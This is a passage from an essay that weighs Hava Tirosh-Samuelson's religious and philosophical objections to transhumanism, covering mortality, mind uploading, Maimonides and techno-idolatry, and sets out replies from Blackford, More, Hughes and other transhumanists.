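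Her best support comes from Hans Jonas, a German-Jewish philosopher and early critic of biotechnology. Jonas regarded mortality as both a burden and a blessing. Living things must constantly struggle to stay alive under the threat of death, and he thought this struggle made value possible in an "otherwise indifferent universe". He also thought death makes room for new people, who bring novelty and creativity.

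Jonas was Jewish, but his argument does not rely on Judaism. The argument works better against immortality than against long life. A person whose cells never aged could still drown or be hit by a bus, so their existence would still be under threat. His point about birth is more relevant to de Grey, because people who lived for centuries might need to have far fewer children to avoid overcrowding.

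Tirosh-Samuelson's Jewish objection is that God created humans as finite beings, and that postponing death indefinitely is a rebellion against him. Yet rabbinic Judaism also teaches the resurrection of the dead, as she points out when discussing Kurzweil's father. So a believer cannot easily object to defeating death, only to humans doing it now instead of waiting for God. Jonas's argument applies even to resurrection by God, because if value depends on the threat of death, a resurrected person who could never die again would also lack value.

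### The copy and the person

Tirosh-Samuelson gives two reasons why an uploaded mind would not be the person. The first is that a person needs a body. She says in the interview that a digital version of her could outlast her and mean something to those who cared about her, but it would only represent her. The second is that nobody is merely a pattern of information, because each person is unique. She associates this idea with Emmanuel Levinas, a Jewish philosopher who traced moral obligation to the face of another person, but neither reason requires Jewish belief.

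Kurzweil could answer the first argument by supplying a body, as he intends to. She would then have to say that only the original living body will do. Lorrimar gives her some support with studies suggesting that people's use of metaphor depends on living in a body. But this might show only that an upload would think differently, and people also think differently after a stroke. The argument from uniqueness is weaker still, since a pattern can also be unique, as a fingerprint is.

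She only hints at a stronger argument. In a 2016 lecture, she said that transhumanists "want us to commit suicide in a sense" (*Tirosh-Samuelson Isn't Down with Transhumanism*, The Chautauquan Daily, 2016). If technicians copied a woman's brain without harming her, she would wake up as mortal as before, and the copy would be someone else with her memories. It is hard to see how killing her during the procedure would turn the copy into her. Some philosophers reply that a person survives as long as her memory and character continue, and the question remains open.

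### Maimonides

The medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides is an awkward precedent for Tirosh-Samuelson because he taught, as transhumanists do, that minds could outlive their bodies. He followed Aristotle, who conceived of God as a mind that eternally contemplates itself. Maimonides and the Muslim philosopher Ibn Rushd thought that the most developed human minds could attain perfect knowledge and enjoy endless intellectual activity without a body. In the Metanexus essay, Tirosh-Samuelson asks whether this makes Maimonides the first transhumanist and answers, "Not really."

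She can't base the contrast on the body, since Maimonides' immortals have no bodies, while Kurzweil's have at least virtual ones. She can't base it on uniqueness either, since by her own account people had already raised that point in the thirteenth-century debate about Maimonides' legacy.

So the difference between Maimonides and the transhumanists must lie in how they treat the boundary between human and divine. Maimonides placed Moses above all other humans in understanding, she says, but did not consider him God or even one of the Separate Intellects, the philosophers' version of angels. Moses stayed human and turned what he understood into laws for other people. Transhumanists try to erase the boundary when they imagine humans fusing with intelligent machines.

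This objection does need a religious premise that not all Jews have shared. In the Patheos interview, she acknowledges that ideas of human deification occur in Jewish mysticism and in the ancient traditions about Enoch, though she says most forms of Judaism keep God and humans apart. It is also unclear whether merging with a machine crosses that boundary, because a very intelligent machine is still something people made. Tirosh-Samuelson should readily agree, since she herself criticizes those who treat technology as divine.

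Her work on happiness suggests a better contrast. In Maimonides' account, people reach immortality by perfecting their understanding, whereas the uploading Kurzweil describes would not require the person to understand anything. A secular reader who values achievement could accept that difference without taking a view on God.

### Technology as an idol

Tirosh-Samuelson (2021), in *The Paradoxes of Transhumanism*, calls transhumanism "techno-idolatry". To her, idolatry is venerating something that is not God as if it were God. The error, she argues, is expecting salvation from technology. She does not object to using technology to improve life, and she notes that Judaism has long accepted healing technologies. She applies the charge of idolatry to the admirers of Steve Jobs, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg, and to technology companies that collect and sell personal data.

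Sherbert replies that she confuses an idol with a fetish, terms he takes from the philosopher Jacques Derrida. An idol replaces God, while a fetish stands in for something absent and points beyond itself. Jews revere the shofar, the ram's horn blown at the New Year, without mistaking it for God. Sherbert thinks that many transhumanists see AI similarly, as a sign of a future that is still open, and that their talk of gods is often metaphorical.

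The distinction is useful, but it does not defend Kurzweil against her criticism. Sherbert himself says that Kurzweil turns a fetish into an idol by confidently setting a date for the Singularity, so he and Tirosh-Samuelson agree about her main example. His test also seems too broad. He thinks people create an idol when they treat a future event as inevitable, but astronomers treat the next eclipse as inevitable without idolizing it.

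Sherbert's other complaint is more damaging. Tirosh-Samuelson claims that transhumanism "has made us all obsessed with and addicted to technology", and he objects that she confuses a futurist movement with digital capitalism as a whole. He seems right, since the movement is tiny by her own count, and companies had commercial reasons to build addictive products whether or not their employees believed in mind uploading.

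This objection depends on religion more than her others do, because an atheist has no God for technology to replace. Without belief in God, the objection becomes that people trust technology to do more than it can, and whether that is true depends on what the technology can do.

### Forecasts and evidence

In her 2016 lecture, Tirosh-Samuelson responded to other speakers that week who had presented AI and robotic bodies as the latest step in a process that began with stone tools. She distinguished horizontal from vertical transcendence, The Chautauquan Daily reports. Horizontal transcendence makes small improvements to the human condition, as reading glasses do. Vertical transcendence ends that condition and turns the species into something else. She objects that transhumanists use the familiar benefits of horizontal transcendence to make vertical transcendence seem normal.

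This is a good objection, and it doesn't depend on a Jewish premise. People can want a modest improvement, such as reading glasses, without wanting to become something other than human. But many small improvements could add up to a new kind of being, so the distinction is more useful for separating people's aims than for sorting technologies. In *Religion, Science, and Technology in the Post-Secular Age*, Tirosh-Samuelson (2017) describes a related mixture, in which people expect technology to deliver transcendence within the "immanent frame", Charles Taylor's term for a natural order understood without reference to God.

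She also complained in the lecture that transhumanists consider their future inevitable, imminent and good, even though, she said, Kurzweil had already postponed the Singularity from 2030 to 2045. That example is doubtful, because Sherbert cites Kurzweil's books of 2005 and 2024 for the 2045 date, which suggests that Kurzweil has kept to the same date.

A forecast that resembles an apocalyptic prophecy can still be true. The resemblance is a reason to examine the evidence carefully, because people who badly want something may accept weak evidence for it.

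For superhuman AI, that evidence now includes measured progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most were too cautious. None of this supports uploading or immortality, because a machine can outperform every human researcher without being a copy of any person.

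In the Patheos interview that accompanied the 2022 book, Tirosh-Samuelson says that most futuristic scenarios fail and that "we never challenge the prognosticator" afterwards. Todd did check the forecasters, and found that on AI they had mostly underestimated progress. She calls interest in futurism a matter of taste, and says that as a historian she finds the past more productive. Her reluctance is also religious, because she thinks the remote future is beyond human knowledge since humans are not gods. That may be a good reason to ignore Moravec's thinking universe, but it doesn't apply to the AI Futures Project's forecast, which is about next year.

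## How did transhumanists answer her?

Few transhumanists have answered Tirosh-Samuelson directly. The best-known replies, ten essays in the February 2009 issue of *The Global Spiral*, predate her article on secularist faith by almost four years. At least three of them address her fellow contributors to the 2008 issue. Max More wrote against Don Ihde, the Australian philosopher Russell Blackford against Ted Peters, and Michael LaTorra, a Zen priest on the board of the World Transhumanist Association, against Andrew Pickering. Others defended transhumanism more generally. IEET's *Global Spiral Publishes Ten Defenses of Transhumanism* (2009) lists essays by Nick Bostrom on posthuman dignity and by Mark Walker on transhumanism as the best bet for preventing the extinction of civilization.

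The only detailed reply to her own writing seems to be a blog post, *On "Engaging Transhumanism"* (Blackford, 2008), which criticised her editorial in the month it appeared. No transhumanist seems to have answered the 2012 article in similar detail, but several of the earlier arguments also apply to it.

### One scenario or many?

Blackford liked the editorial's opening description of transhumanism as a "cluster of futuristic scenarios". But he complained that she then picked one scenario, in which people escape death by moving their minds into machines, and presented it as what transhumanists believe. He pointed out that transhumanists disagree about whether uploading will ever be possible and whether the upload would be the same person, and that some doubt the whole idea of a Singularity. He also objected to her reliance on Simon Young's *Designer Evolution*, which he said was unpopular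 with most of the transhumanists he knew.

Some of her odder claims came from Young. She attributed to transhumanists his view that evolution has a purpose and that humanity is its peak. One of Blackford's readers asked whether this would mean that humanity could not be improved. She also wrote that transhumanists criticize environmentalists for respecting other species and resisting heavy logging and pollution. Blackford replied that these are separate issues, since a person can want a better memory and also want to save old forests.

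He was right about Young, and Tirosh-Samuelson's later work is more careful. In her 2011 Metanexus essay she still summarises Young, but she also summarises a quite different thinker and concedes that transhumanists "do not speak in one voice". Another of Blackford's readers had asked why she did not use the *Transhumanist FAQ*, and in 2012 she took her definition of transhumanism from it. She may have made these changes without seeing the post.

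Blackford's point about uploading is less secure. LaTorra made the same point in his reply to Pickering, Metanexus' *H+: Transhumanism*. Pickering had narrowed transhumanism to "cybernetic immortality", and LaTorra noticed that Pickering's only source on the movement was Tirosh-Samuelson's 2007 lecture, so his reply is indirectly about her. He says many transhumanists want long-lived bodies with implants, and that nobody could be sure of having achieved immortality, since a person who had lived ten billion years could still die in the next hour.

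But the movement's own surveys suggest that she had not picked a fringe idea. *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views* (Hughes, 2007) reports surveys of the World Transhumanist Association in 2004 and 2005, to which more than 1,100 members responded. 78% of respondents said they would consider uploading if it were the only way to continue as a conscious person. This shows that most of them did not find the idea absurd or repellent, though not that uploading was their goal.

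LaTorra also corrected Pickering about uploading, saying it would copy a mind into a computer rather than move it there. This supports Tirosh-Samuelson's argument that the upload would not be the person. LaTorra thinks a self is a pattern that could appear in another body, a view she rejects, but he gives little argument for it.

### The dispute over Huxley

In Metanexus' *Introduction to "H+: Transhumanism Answers Its Critics"*, Natasha Vita-More, who edited the replies, wondered why the critics had not simply emailed or telephoned some transhumanists. Blackford (2009) wrote in *How to avoid a spiral of nonsense; or, the transhumanists strike back* that the Arizona project had not invited a single transhumanist at any stage. This is wrong, because Hughes spoke there and LaTorra attended an event in 2007. The complaint is fair only about the 2008 workshop.

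Vita-More's more important objection is that it is a misconception to see the movement as Julian Huxley's brainchild, since it took shape in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Max More, in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, adds that the movement coined its name independently and that Huxley's use of the word was discovered years later. Tirosh-Samuelson's 2012 argument starts from Huxley's "religion without revelation". If More is right, she has shown that Huxley's ideas resemble those of the modern movement, but not that the movement grew out of them.

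The forerunners they offer instead of Huxley are hardly more secular. Vita-More's list begins with Dante and includes the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. More includes Fedorov and quotes at length from Pico della Mirandola, a Renaissance Christian who imagined God telling Adam to choose his own form. Such lists prove little, because people draw them up afterwards. But replacing Huxley with Dante and Fedorov does not make the religious reading less plausible.

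### Perfection and progress

Tirosh-Samuelson counts the pursuit of perfection among the features that transhumanists share with religious believers. The best-known argument against this is in *H+: True Transhumanism*, Max More's reply to Ihde, published by Metanexus. More says that perfection and paradise are religious ideas and that transhumanists want continual improvement. He coined "extropia" as an alternative to "utopia", for a goal that moves further away as people approach it. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, he says that critics confuse perpetual change with a state in which nothing changes.

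Max More allows some exceptions. He says that some Singularitarians, who expect a Singularity, may be prone to a kind of magical thinking, and that David Pearce hopes to eliminate all suffering. Both exceptions matter, because Pearce co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and Tirosh-Samuelson worries most about the Singularitarians. Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, reports that the Singularitarians and their libertarian allies had come to dominate the movement after a campaign for control of the association's board in 2009. Hughes belonged to the left wing, which lost, so he may exaggerate. He also says that only a minority of transhumanists expected a Singularity by 2050. Still, if More excludes the Singularitarians from "true" transhumanism, he is defending the part of the movement that Tirosh-Samuelson objects to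 least.

Another problem with More's argument is that people can pursue endless improvement as a religious ideal, as Tirosh-Samuelson does. More came close to this point in a talk to Mormon transhumanists, *Apotheosis and Perpetual Progress* (More 2012). He told them that transhumanists believe in "perfecting" rather than perfection, and remarked that Pico's God sounds more like a Mormon than a Christian. He shows that many transhumanists do not expect a final perfect state, but not that this makes them different from religious believers.

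Transhumanists have a better answer to her claim that they see the future as *necessarily* better than the past. Blackford gives it in *H+: Trite Truths About Technology*, his reply to Peters, published by Metanexus. Peters had argued that people who do not expect God to bring about the future must rely on a doctrine of progress. Blackford replies that a person can expect the future to develop from the present through natural causes and still fear that it will be terrible. He lists six "trite truths", including that new technologies involve trade-offs and that some people will use them maliciously, and he thinks most transhumanists already know them.

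This seems true of the movement as a whole, but not of everyone in it. Hughes says that most Singularitarians expect the technology to arrive whatever people do, and that Kurzweil believes his trends have continued unhindered through wars, plagues and depressions. So her claim is true of Kurzweil and his followers, but she applied it to transhumanists generally.

Blackford also argues that critics leave untouched transhumanism's "essential idea" that it is desirable, within limits that need investigation, to use technology to enhance human capacities. This idea is modest enough that Tirosh-Samuelson could accept much of it. But in the same essay, Blackford mentions people who imagine turning whole galaxies into a medium for blissful consciousness. A critic may discuss them too, as long as she does not treat them as typical.

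### Is it a religion?

Transhumanists disagree about whether their movement is a religion. John Messerly rejects the label in *Is Transhumanism A Religion?* (2018), an essay for the IEET. He grants that transhumanists want some of the same things as believers, including infinite being and infinite bliss. But he compares religious belief to claiming that unicorns exist, and transhumanism to using biotechnology to create them, and says there is a great difference between the two.

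Messerly disagrees with Tirosh-Samuelson less than it appears, since she also says that transhumanism differs from religion mainly in its method. He thinks this difference is large enough to make transhumanism something other than a faith, while she does not. His comparison also assumes that the engineering will work. An engineer could start making a unicorn by adding a horn to a horse, but nobody knows how to start making infinite bliss.

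More's position is closer to hers than Messerly's is. He says that transhumanism can fulfil some of the same functions as a religion, but without a higher power or faith. He thereby concedes much of what she needs under a functional definition of religion, but nothing under a substantive one. He prefers to call transhumanism a "eupraxsophy", the humanist Paul Kurtz's word for a nonreligious way of life based on reason and science.

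Hughes accepts that transhumanism and religion have a common ancestry. His article appeared alongside hers in the 2012 *Zygon* issue and cites her on Huxley, Haldane and Bernal. He starts with Gilgamesh, the Mesopotamian king who sought immortality, then turns to Isaiah, Paul's promise of imperishable bodies and a Buddhist prophecy that people will live for 80,000 years. He argues that whenever people have prophesied a perfect society, they have also promised longer and healthier lives. Enlightenment thinkers then proposed to achieve both through science. The Marquis de Condorcet, for example, thought people would eventually overcome disease and death as well as oppression.

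Hughes is harsher than Tirosh-Samuelson about the Singularitarians, whom he calls a "millennialist spinoff sect". He compares their expectations with those of evangelicals awaiting the Rapture. He says most Singularitarians angrily reject such comparisons and insist that their forecasts rest on science alone. Kurzweil takes the comparisons more lightly, and one of his books includes a joke picture of him as a street prophet.

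Hughes argued in his 2007 paper, given at Arizona State, that transhumanism is compatible with religions, not that it is one. Buddhists already believe that a mind can pass from an animal to a human to a god, and rabbis have tended to approve of reproductive technology when it helps married couples have children. He is less reliable when he says that Judaism has no concept of a supernatural soul, since Jewish mystics and philosophers wrote a great deal about one. Tirosh-Samuelson reports that Hughes called on transhumanists to regard their movement as a religion, but that sounds more like Gregory Jordan. Hughes's paper predicts that groups within existing faiths will adopt enhancement and work it into their theologies.

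His surveys show how many members already combined the two:

| | 2004–2005 surveys | 2007 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Secular or atheist | 62% | about two-thirds |
| Religious or spiritual | 24% | about a third |
| Other or don't know | 14% | not given |

In the earlier surveys, 93% of respondents said they expected progress to come from human accomplishment and not from divine intervention or grace, so even most of the religious members must have thought so. These figures are almost two decades old and cover only the members who chose to answer.

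Transhumanism could function as a religion even if a person can be both a Christian and a transhumanist. Few people belong to two religions, so being able to combine them may suggest that transhumanism is not one, but many people in Japan follow both Buddhist and Shinto practices.

Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, welcomes the overlap between transhumanism and religion. He wrote his 2024 essay *A False Account of Transhumanism* in response to the neuroscientist Àlex Gómez-Marín, not Tirosh-Samuelson, but his general position is relevant to her reading. He agrees that transhumanism often functions as "misrecognized religion" and sees nothing wrong with that. He believes in theosis, the doctrine that humans can share in God's nature, and says that people should become "new Gods" by healing and raising one another. He thinks most secular transhumanists hold similar ideas in practice,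 though they would reject his words for them.

The Mormon Transhumanist Association dates from 2006, when it became the first religious affiliate of the World Transhumanist Association. In a document from that year, its members compared the Singularity with the Millennium, the age of peace that Mormons expect, and suggested that humans might themselves carry out the resurrection. Cannon is less enthusiastic about the Singularity. He considers it a "failure scenario" because people who could no longer predict or control technology would almost certainly be doomed.

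Cannon accepts something close to Tirosh-Samuelson's claim that transhumanism works like a religion but rejects her claim that its hopes are misguided, which shows why it is important to keep the two claims separate. Her objection that transhumanists erase the boundary between God and humans doesn't persuade him, because in his religion people are supposed to cross it. He is a less reliable witness about his secular colleagues. As a believer, he is likely to see religion in them, and it is hard to say what evidence would show he was wrong.

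### What she could say back

Tirosh-Samuelson could grant that transhumanists do not expect a perfect final state and still keep most of her objections. More's idea of perpetual progress leaves open whether people should accept death and whether technology can give them good character.

Transhumanists have replied to the argument about death, though not to her by name. She asked what anyone would do with 500 years. In his talk to the Mormons, More said that nobody has to plan it all in advance, since people's interests change. Someone who hoped to unify physics might find that somebody else had done it, and move on. That is a good answer to the fear of boredom. He also mocked critics who say that life can be too long but never say how long, as if life lost its meaning on a person's 81st birthday. This is less convincing, because childhood and adulthood differ even though no exact day separates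 them.

Tirosh-Samuelson also thinks that growing frail teaches compassion and forgiveness. Hughes had addressed this kind of argument in 2007. He said that people who have suffered often tell themselves it taught them something, but few would infect others with a disease to teach them the same lesson. Tirosh-Samuelson proposes only accepting ageing, not making anyone ill. Yet if doctors could treat ageing, it would be hard to defend refusing others the treatment for the sake of their character.

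Hughes added that posthumans would still face challenges, such as living for millennia or preventing the heat death of the universe. Tirosh-Samuelson could reply that these are the wrong kind of challenge, because there is no obvious reason why preventing the heat death of the universe, however difficult, would make anyone more forgiving.

More says that many transhumanists base their morality on virtue, and his principle of self-transformation includes learning and personal responsibility as well as technology. This answers the charge that transhumanists ignore character. But he also expects posthumans to have "more joy, less anger, or whatever changes each individual prefers". An Aristotelian would object that anger is sometimes the right response, for example to cruelty, and that a person has to learn when it is right rather than rely on what they would prefer to feel.

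More's principle of perpetual progress may even strengthen one of Tirosh-Samuelson's objections. In her 2008 Metanexus editorial, she complained that transhumanists care more about unlimited human potential than about human life as people now live it. Blackford agreed that they do not treasure present experience as such, because they think it can be improved. More says that human nature has no claim on our allegiance, and he wants people not to identify with anything fixed in themselves. If there is no final state, people also never become good enough. Wanting to improve does not have to make people discontented, since a violinist can keep practising and still love the way she plays now, but More's principle gives her no reason to love it.
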